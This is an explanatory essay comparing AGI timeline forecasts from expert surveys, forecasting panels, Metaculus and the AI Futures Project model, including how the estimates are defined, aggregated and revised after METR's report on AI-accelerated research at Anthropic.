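# Weighing AGI timeline estimates that range from a few years to many decades

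## What is being forecast, and how far apart the estimates are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Most people who ask for one want a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some ask about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters have no agreed method for predicting when either will arrive. They survey AI researchers, extend trends in what AI systems can do, model the research process, or collect the judgements of people with a good record of predicting other things. Forecasts made between late 2024 and late 2026 range from 2027 to 2098.

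Planners care about the spread because preparation is slow. A government may need several years to pass a law and staff the agency that enforces it, so officials who expect AGI in 2027 have good reason to work on different things from those who expect it in 2050. The meaning of "short timelines" has also changed. Drawing on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *Broad Timelines* that before ChatGPT the term meant ten to twenty years, while people with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive within thirty. Many people now considered sceptics expect human-level AI within ten or twenty years.

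### What counts as arrival

Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below and plan for it, but the mist thickens gradually as they climb, and none of them could say exactly when they entered it. Superintelligence is the open air above the cloud. Ord thinks it is already getting misty. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that current frontier models deserve to be called AGI, and although Ord would set the bar higher, he grants that the matter is debatable. A forecaster therefore has to pick a threshold before naming a year, and readers who don't know the threshold learn little from the year.

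Ord chooses his threshold by its effects on the world. He estimates when "transformative AI" will arrive, which he loosely defines as AI that is powerful enough to take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with human ones, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He wants a threshold that is useful for planning, because a plan that produces results only after that point will probably do so in a badly disrupted world.

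Other forecasters tie the threshold to jobs. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, counts AI as AGI once it is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter test. It reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with high measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments). In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The human standard is performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The panellists forecast the year when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists,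 which is slightly different from the year it arrives.

In surveys led by Katja Grace, AI Impacts asks published AI researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents date the two milestones more than half a century apart, even though the definitions sound similar.

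On the website Metaculus, where anyone can post a forecast and the site combines them, one question concerns "weakly general" AI and another, with a higher bar, the first "general" AI. Longterm Wiki lists four requirements for the higher bar:

- The system passes a very hard Turing test, in which it must pass for human in conversation.
- It has general robotic abilities, such as assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari.
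- It scores at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a benchmark of academic exam questions.
- It solves at least 90% of the problems in the coding benchmark APPS at the first attempt.

The model car condition requires robotics, which LEAP leaves out. But the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that none of the four conditions covers long independent projects or new scientific insight.

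The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides progress toward superintelligence into stages. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later stage is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The last stage is superintelligence, which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as much better than the best humans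 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A SAR is narrow because it only has to replace the people who build AI. The group dates it separately because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The later stages follow a SAR closely if that process runs fast, but they may lag by years if a shortage of computing power or something else slows it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects them to follow quickly. He also lists other events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out.

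A forecaster with one view of the technology can give dates a decade apart, depending on the milestone. Alexander puts even odds on AGI by 2034. His median is four more years until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and ten years from AGI until AI could, with its own labs and factories, advance technology by a century in one year. He also gives a median delay of ten years before AI actually does half of the knowledge work it could do. Adding these medians to 2034 gives rough dates of 2038, 2044 and 2044, though medians do not strictly add.

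In late October 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the median wait from then to the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Together these put superintelligence in early January 2030, about ten months *before* the site's median for the first general AI. Different people answered the questions, about 1,800 for the first date and 357 for the wait, and the robotics condition may make the general-AI date later. Anyone who quoted "the Metaculus date for AGI" without saying which question it came from could be wrong by three years.

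### A timeline as a probability distribution

A single year is also a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. A full forecast assigns a probability to every year, and most are lopsided in the same way, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive any number of years from now. Ord illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but the older forecast is a good example to learn from.

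The curve rises steeply to a peak in 2028 and then trails off for decades, a shape called right-skewed. The peak is the mode, the single most likely year, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The years after 2028 were each less likely, but together they held most of the probability.

Adding up the yearly figures from the present onwards gives the cumulative probability that the event happens by a given date. Kokotajlo's reached 10% in 2027, 27% in 2028 and 50% in 2030, and did not reach 90% until after 2050. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability passes 50%, here 2030. The 80% interval runs from the 10% date to the 90% date, here from 2027 to beyond 2050, and leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date falls outside it.

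Ord also divides the same curve by US presidential term, which may be easier to picture. The term ending in January 2029 got 28% of the probability, the next one 35% and the one after that 13%, with the remaining 24% spread over everything later. Because no term has a majority, someone who planned only for the most likely one would be planning for something that Kokotajlo himself thought would probably not happen.

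This curve could be fairly summarized as "2028", "2030" or "possibly after 2050". If 2028 passes without such AI, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast, since Kokotajlo gave that outcome nearly a three-in-four chance.

Forecasters report different probability intervals. Ord gives an 80% interval, while LEAP, Alexander and Metaculus give quartiles, the dates by which they put the chance of arrival at 25% and 75%. The range between those dates covers only half of the probability, so it looks narrower than an 80% interval for the same degree of doubt.

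Many forecasts are also conditional. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 applies only if the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% implied by a median gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians that may come from different panellists. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so their dates don't apply if companies or governments do.

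### The estimates

The largest survey in the table is the fourth that AI Impacts has run. Researchers answered it in December 2024, and Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reported the results in September 2026. The condition on HLMI in the table is worded as in the 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median or stated probability | Conditions |
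|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, reported by Portfolio | December 2024, published September 2026 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (2023 wording) |
| The same survey | December 2024, published September 2026 | FAOL: every occupation | 50% by 2098 | None reported |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead | None stated |
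| Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| LEAP superforecasters, same source | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 50% by 2047 | Happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
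| Metaculus | Late October 2026 | First weakly general AI | Median 3 September 2027; quartiles September 2026 and November 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus | Late October 2026 | First general AI, robotics included | Median 8 November 2030; quartiles March 2028 and October 2036 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027, according to every author | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
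| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% during 2027 | None stated |

The SAR forecast of 2027 and the FAOL median of 2098 are 71 years apart. Much of that gap comes from the milestones, since replacing AI researchers is a far smaller task than being able to automate every occupation. But the definitions cannot account for all of it. TED-AI has to beat top experts, while LEAP's AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so TED-AI is the harder target on performance. Yet the AI Futures Project puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, while the LEAP experts' figures imply only about a 20% chance of LEAP's AGI by 2039. LEAP's cost limit and the time its panellists would need to agree might explain a few years of delay, but they hardly explain a gap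 this wide, so some of it must be a real disagreement about where AI is heading.

The rows also differ in age, which matters because the forecasts have been changing quickly. On 20 June 2026 the Metaculus medians were 23 June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI. Four months later the first median was more than nine months earlier and the second more than two years earlier. Eli Lifland, lead author of the November update, had a median for SAR of about 2030 before the update and 2027 after it. The AI Impacts median for HLMI has also moved earlier, over a longer period, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The answers to that latest survey were almost two years old when Lifland and colleagues published, and the LEAP answers were six months old.

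Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. The Metaculus median for general AI was about fifty years away in 2020 and had fallen a long way by early 2025, but according to 80,000 Hours it then rose by two years in the twelve months to February 2026. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

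The rows are also not independent. Alexander says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's numbers, which were later than Kokotajlo's at the time. His estimate should therefore not count as separate evidence, and his undated post may well rest on figures that Lifland has since abandoned. The Metaculus lower quartile for weakly general AI was September 2026, which had already passed about a month before the late-October reading. Perhaps some users had not updated their forecasts, or thought that an existing system would turn out to qualify.

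The table has no row for one striking claim from November because it is not anyone's median estimate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, on how much AI speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation does not address how likely the acceleration is to compound, so listing "within a year" as her median would misreport her.

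Anyone planning around these estimates has to decide how much weight to give the large panels, the small group with the short dates and the individuals in between, and so what probability to put on each period. They then have to decide what to do, and the same forecast can give people different reasons to hurry. Suppose two officials agree on a 20% chance of AGI within five years. One is drafting emergency powers that could take effect in months, and the other is deciding whether to fund a research institute that will need a decade to produce anything.

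## The case for relying on large expert panels and trained forecasters

Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and an outsider who chooses one of them to believe is relying mostly on their own ability to judge experts. An official with no settled view of AI can avoid having to make that choice by starting with large panels, such as a survey of more than a thousand researchers.

A large panel also limits the influence of its most enthusiastic members. In an average of 1,580 equally weighted answers, one person who is certain that AGI will arrive next year raises the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a hundred such people raise it by little more than six points. Small groups lack that protection. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the nonprofits that mainly fear existential risk from AI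 as a small world. In such a setting, people can easily repeat one group's numbers as their own opinion, as happened when Alexander deferred to the AI Futures Project. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, so asking more researchers won't help if most of them have missed the same development.

Supporters of the panels also point to incentives. A company leader who names an early year may find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as expecting AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. LEAP's average expert did not expect progress that fast. Most university researchers earn nothing extra by predicting an early date. But they do benefit from public excitement about their field, and some may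 predict later dates for fear of sounding like salesmen.

Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, which most AI researchers lack. They usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for the case at hand. They also practise calibration, which means learning to assign probabilities so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen. However, their records come mostly from questions with answers within months or a few years, and it isn't obvious which past events should supply the base rate for AGI.

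Governments already rely on guesses about AI when they choose between speeding up a technology and regulating it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace defends the organization's surveys by arguing that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. She would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist, and she treats the survey's numbers as rough estimates.

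### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts has run its survey four times with nearly the same questions, so the results show how opinion has changed. The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for HLMI, the survey's milestone for AI that can do every task, come from Portfolio.

| Round | Where the invited authors had published | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
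|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | The same two | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | Those two, three other conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The largest shift, of twelve years, came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was released between those surveys, but AI Impacts also went from recruiting at two venues to six, so part of the shift could come from asking different people. The move from 2047 to 2042 is better evidence that researchers changed their minds, because both surveys drew on the same venues.

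For the fourth round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%. After the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained for the analysis.

The organisers try to limit bias in who replies. They write to every author they can reach, announce the survey in advance, send many reminders and pay respondents about $50. They also keep the invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress". Before sending out each question, they have test respondents think aloud while answering it, to learn how people understand the wording. Most questions go to a random fraction of the sample, so AI Impacts can ask more of them without making the survey longer. In 2023, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, on average.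 They most often skipped the one about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, but 90% still answered it.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains how AI Impacts turns answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) into a date. The instructions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Half give the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reaches 10% by 2027, so even this group, whose timelines are comparatively long, saw some chance of a very early arrival.

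### Later dates from the same data

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey before the fourth round's results came out. His dates are later than the usual headline from 2023, which was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. On his reading, the median expert thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

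Adamczewski's result differs from AI Impacts' partly because he combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations, for which respondents give much later dates. He also describes the median expert, while AI Impacts averages all the experts' curves.

He would rather people not reduce the survey to the year with a 50% chance. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests giving a range, with 2048 to 2103 as the period in which experts consider it likeliest that machines will become able to do all human work. The experts disagree more than that summary suggests. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, so a quarter thought full automation by then was close to impossible and another quarter thought it was clearly more likely than not. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

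At least a quarter of the experts were therefore certain, or nearly so, that machines would be able to do all human work within eighty years. That much certainty about something so far off is hard to defend, whether the forecast is that it will happen or that it won't. This also supports adding trained forecasters to a panel, because calibration practice teaches people to avoid such answers.

### A standing panel with superforecasters on it

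The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists as its experts and compares their answers with the general public's. The institute says the panel also includes industry leaders and policy researchers. The survey topics rotate through subjects such as robotics, the economy and security, so the panel does not produce a new date for AGI each month.

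Because a standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, its organisers can tell when members change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters, who had started out more sceptical, rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

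The spring survey, LEAP's eighth, also produced the AGI medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute chose the experts for their knowledge of AI and the superforecasters for their accuracy on other subjects. Their close agreement gives the panel view some support, but less than it otherwise would because both groups were reading much the same public evidence.

The superforecasters were not always more cautious than the experts. LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

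Some of LEAP's results are easy to misread because the questions ask panellists to predict what other panellists will say. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report gave the "rapid" progress scenario a 23% probability by 2030, but the institute corrected this after a reader objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI. An expert could predict that while giving the scenario itself almost no chance. LEAP's AGI question is similar, because it asks when most panellists will agree that AGI has arrived.

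The institute had brought experts and superforecasters together before, in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants forecast threats to humanity's survival and tried to change each other's minds. Its best-known forecasts are about extinction rather than when AGI will arrive. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the tournament's estimate for extinction caused by AI this century as near 3%. The tournament is now mostly of historical interest for timelines, but one finding from the organisers' report still matters for reading surveys. As AI Impacts recounts, one group of respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace knows of no other study that has found this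 effect.

### Why many researchers expect a long wait

In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers what it would take to reach AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough and 26.2% said they might be. For superintelligence, 69.6% said a breakthrough is necessary, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, so a researcher who thinks one is missing has good reason to spread probability over several decades.

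Alexander, a commentator whose own median is 2034, describes more specific obstacles in Astral Codex Ten. AI may be harder to improve near the top of the human range, because there is less expert work at that level to learn from. It may also need to keep learning on the job, and today's workaround of having a system keep notes for itself may not be an adequate substitute. Alexander also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which would slow progress more than he expects if better algorithms have depended on growing computing power. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is wrong about everything.

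Slow adoption, which people often add to this list, is a reason to expect late effects, but it shouldn't have much influence on either panel's dates. AI Impacts tells its respondents to ignore it, and LEAP requires only that the system be on sale at a limited cost. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being in use at most jobs, although AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. A labour ministry planning for unemployment can reasonably add years for adoption, but an agency worried about a dangerous system inside a company's own laboratory cannot.

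### Who answers, and how carefully

Nine in ten invitations to AI Impacts' fourth survey round got no response. Grace, writing about the 2023 round's 15% response rate, argues that such figures are normal. She cites Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% when they surveyed AI researchers using a similar recruiting method. The main concern is that the researchers who didn't reply may think differently from those who did, which a normal response rate doesn't rule out.

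Grace has good evidence that extra participation by worried researchers can't explain the survey's results on extinction. In 2023, respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in those impacts.

This check does not cover the dates, for which there is less evidence. One known bias makes them slightly too late, because researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI earlier as a group but were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Women were also less likely to respond, at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the population.

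Pollsters usually correct such imbalances by giving more weight to the groups that responded less. This requires knowing the true make-up of the population, which nobody knows for AI experts. For this reason, Pew Research Center (2025) did not weight the answers of the 1,013 experts in the United States it surveyed, whom it found through the programmes of 21 conferences. Low response therefore makes the 2042 date less certain, but it gives no particular reason to move the date later.

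The fourth survey's authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws. Inviting more of them, in proportion to their numbers, would barely shift the average, for the same reason that a few enthusiasts don't. Their under-representation matters only if people inside the companies know something that other researchers don't, and in that case a planner should give them extra weight. A supporter of the panels would reply that the same people have the most to gain from a short timeline. The panels' distance from the companies frees them from that interest but also prevents them from seeing unpublished work.

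Researchers spend about 15 minutes on the whole AI Impacts survey, so nobody builds a model of AI progress before answering. Grace concedes that answers change with how a question is framed, and that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, although their combined judgement may still be good. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that when the 2023 results came out, the researchers behind the survey warned against treating such predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth".

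More careful survey methods exist. In a study of AI risks that IDM describes, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative had 272 experts give anonymous ratings over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts read each other's reasoning and could revise their ratings. The study did not ask for a date for AGI, but a timeline survey could use the same procedure. LEAP already does part of this by collecting written reasons along with the numbers. Its experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, even though their milestone should be easier because it leaves out physical work. Haste therefore probably doesn't explain why the researchers' dates are late.

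### How old the answers are

The age of the AI Impacts figures is a more serious problem. The answers to the fourth survey, from December 2024, were some 20 months old when the results appeared. The HLMI date had moved five years earlier in the roughly 14 months since the third survey, which went out in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). If it had kept moving at that pace, researchers surveyed in November 2026 would have given a date of about 2034, or about 2037 at the slower average pace since 2016. Both figures are extrapolations and no substitute for a new survey, but a planner who treats the fourth survey's date of 2042 as the current view of AI researchers is probably several years behind them.

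In the more recent Cybernews survey, which closed on 9 October 2026, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together these groups make up about two-thirds of the sample. Only 3.9% thought AGI impossible. At least 18% must have believed both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it will be here within five years, so people who think a breakthrough is missing don't always expect AGI to be far off.

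The Cybernews survey adds a reason to doubt that short dates are confined to company leaders and a few safety groups. It does not show that researchers now expect HLMI by 2031, because it asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, whereas HLMI must do every task. The sample of 103 is also small enough for a few dozen unusual respondents to change the result.

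LEAP's answers are more recent than those of AI Impacts, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Neither panel had seen METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI development was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

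AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute could show respondents that report and ask their questions again. But respondents would have trouble judging it because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considers proprietary. They would have to decide how much to trust the four people who had seen the redacted evidence.

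## The case for relying on forecasters closest to current evidence

The AI Futures Project published new forecast dates five days after METR released its report on Anthropic. No large survey can respond that quickly, which is one reason to give more weight to a few people who follow frontier AI full time. Unlike typical survey respondents, they see new evidence as it appears, explain how they get from it to a date, and revise the date in public.

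In December 2025 the AI Futures Project explained why it doesn't simply defer to experts. The group sees nothing close to a consensus among AI researchers and doubts that most have thought much about forecasting AGI. It notes that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking for years instead of probabilities changed the answers substantially. It instead published a quantitative model on a website where readers can replace the group's numbers with their own. It concedes that measurements support only some of those numbers, that the rest are intuitive guesses, and that nobody should trust the model completely.

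A published model is most useful to people who disagree with it. If it gives a date of 2032, they can find the assumption that produces that date and see what happens when it changes, which they can't do with a survey respondent's answer of "2042".

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The model begins with coding. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes with a given reliability. The horizon has been doubling every few months, so the simplest forecast extends that trend until it reaches the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The AI Futures Project then adjusts for three things:

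- Growth in computing power and research staff may slow, which would bend the trend down.
- AI already helps with AI research, which would bend it up.
- A system that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the authors expect the doublings to come faster and faster at some point.

Once AI has automated coding, a company can set up experiments much faster, but it still has limited computing power to run them. Progress then depends more on research taste, the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model tracks how AI's taste improves until it matches that of the top human researcher, when the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, or if its taste improves quickly.

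After that, AI does all the research that improves AI. New ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more research effort, but the AI researchers' research taste also improves, so they learn more from each experiment. If their taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Otherwise progress slows until more computing power arrives. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months of a SAR to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out. The modelers describe the step from research skill to general ability, which sets the date for TED-AI, as very rough.

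Each author runs the model many times with different parameter values, then adjusts the result by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo's intuition was that automated coding was no more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model, which predicted a later date.

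The blogger titotal had criticized the group's previous model in 2025, partly for assuming that doublings speed up. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months, so the curve reaches infinity in just over four years whether today's horizon is an hour or a second. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed speedup and hardly at all on the measured horizon.

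The group later acknowledged much the same weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They added a method that depends less on this speedup. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

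The answer is sensitive to the starting value, which is hard to estimate. Kokotajlo took 1.04x, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4x in April. With his other two numbers unchanged, starting at 1.04x gives spring 2030 and starting at 4x gives autumn 2027. The group also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue, and was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is some reassurance, though the same few people chose the inputs for each method.

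### How the dates have moved

The group has not always dated the same milestone, so its revisions are easy to misread.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo: median 2028, mode 2027 | His median had been 2027 when work on the scenario began |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: mid-2032 | A new model, with less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
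| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons and an easier threshold |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | New methods and data |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, according to every author | METR's report |
| 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's report |

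The August dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, and the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. The rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

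Changes in the AI Futures Project's dates reflect its methods and impressions as well as new evidence. The group says its December revision, which moved its dates by years, came more from better modelling than from new evidence. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that the trend in time horizons had turned out faster than they thought. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, had impressed him.

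The group's dates have moved in both directions, which counts in its favour. Someone whose revisions always went the same way could have predicted the next one and should have made it already. However, the November revision was much larger than it looks in the table, because a SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder. In August, Lifland gave even odds on automated coding by January 2030, but three months later he expected a SAR in 2027.

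His August forecast also had an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. The upper ends were forty years apart even though the two men shared a model and most of their evidence, so a planner who wants to follow the AI Futures Project still has to choose which member's forecast to use.

### What METR measured, what it judged and what Anthropic removed

The November dates are based mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys.

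METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval does not account for all of METR's choices of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 times.

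METR has two explanations for that lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration never happened.

Outsiders could not have found the full acceleration on their own. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7x, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased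 models rule out that reading. This is the best example so far of evidence available to forecasters close to the companies but not to survey respondents.

The rest of METR's conclusions are judgements. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and think other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. They saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though they changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the project.

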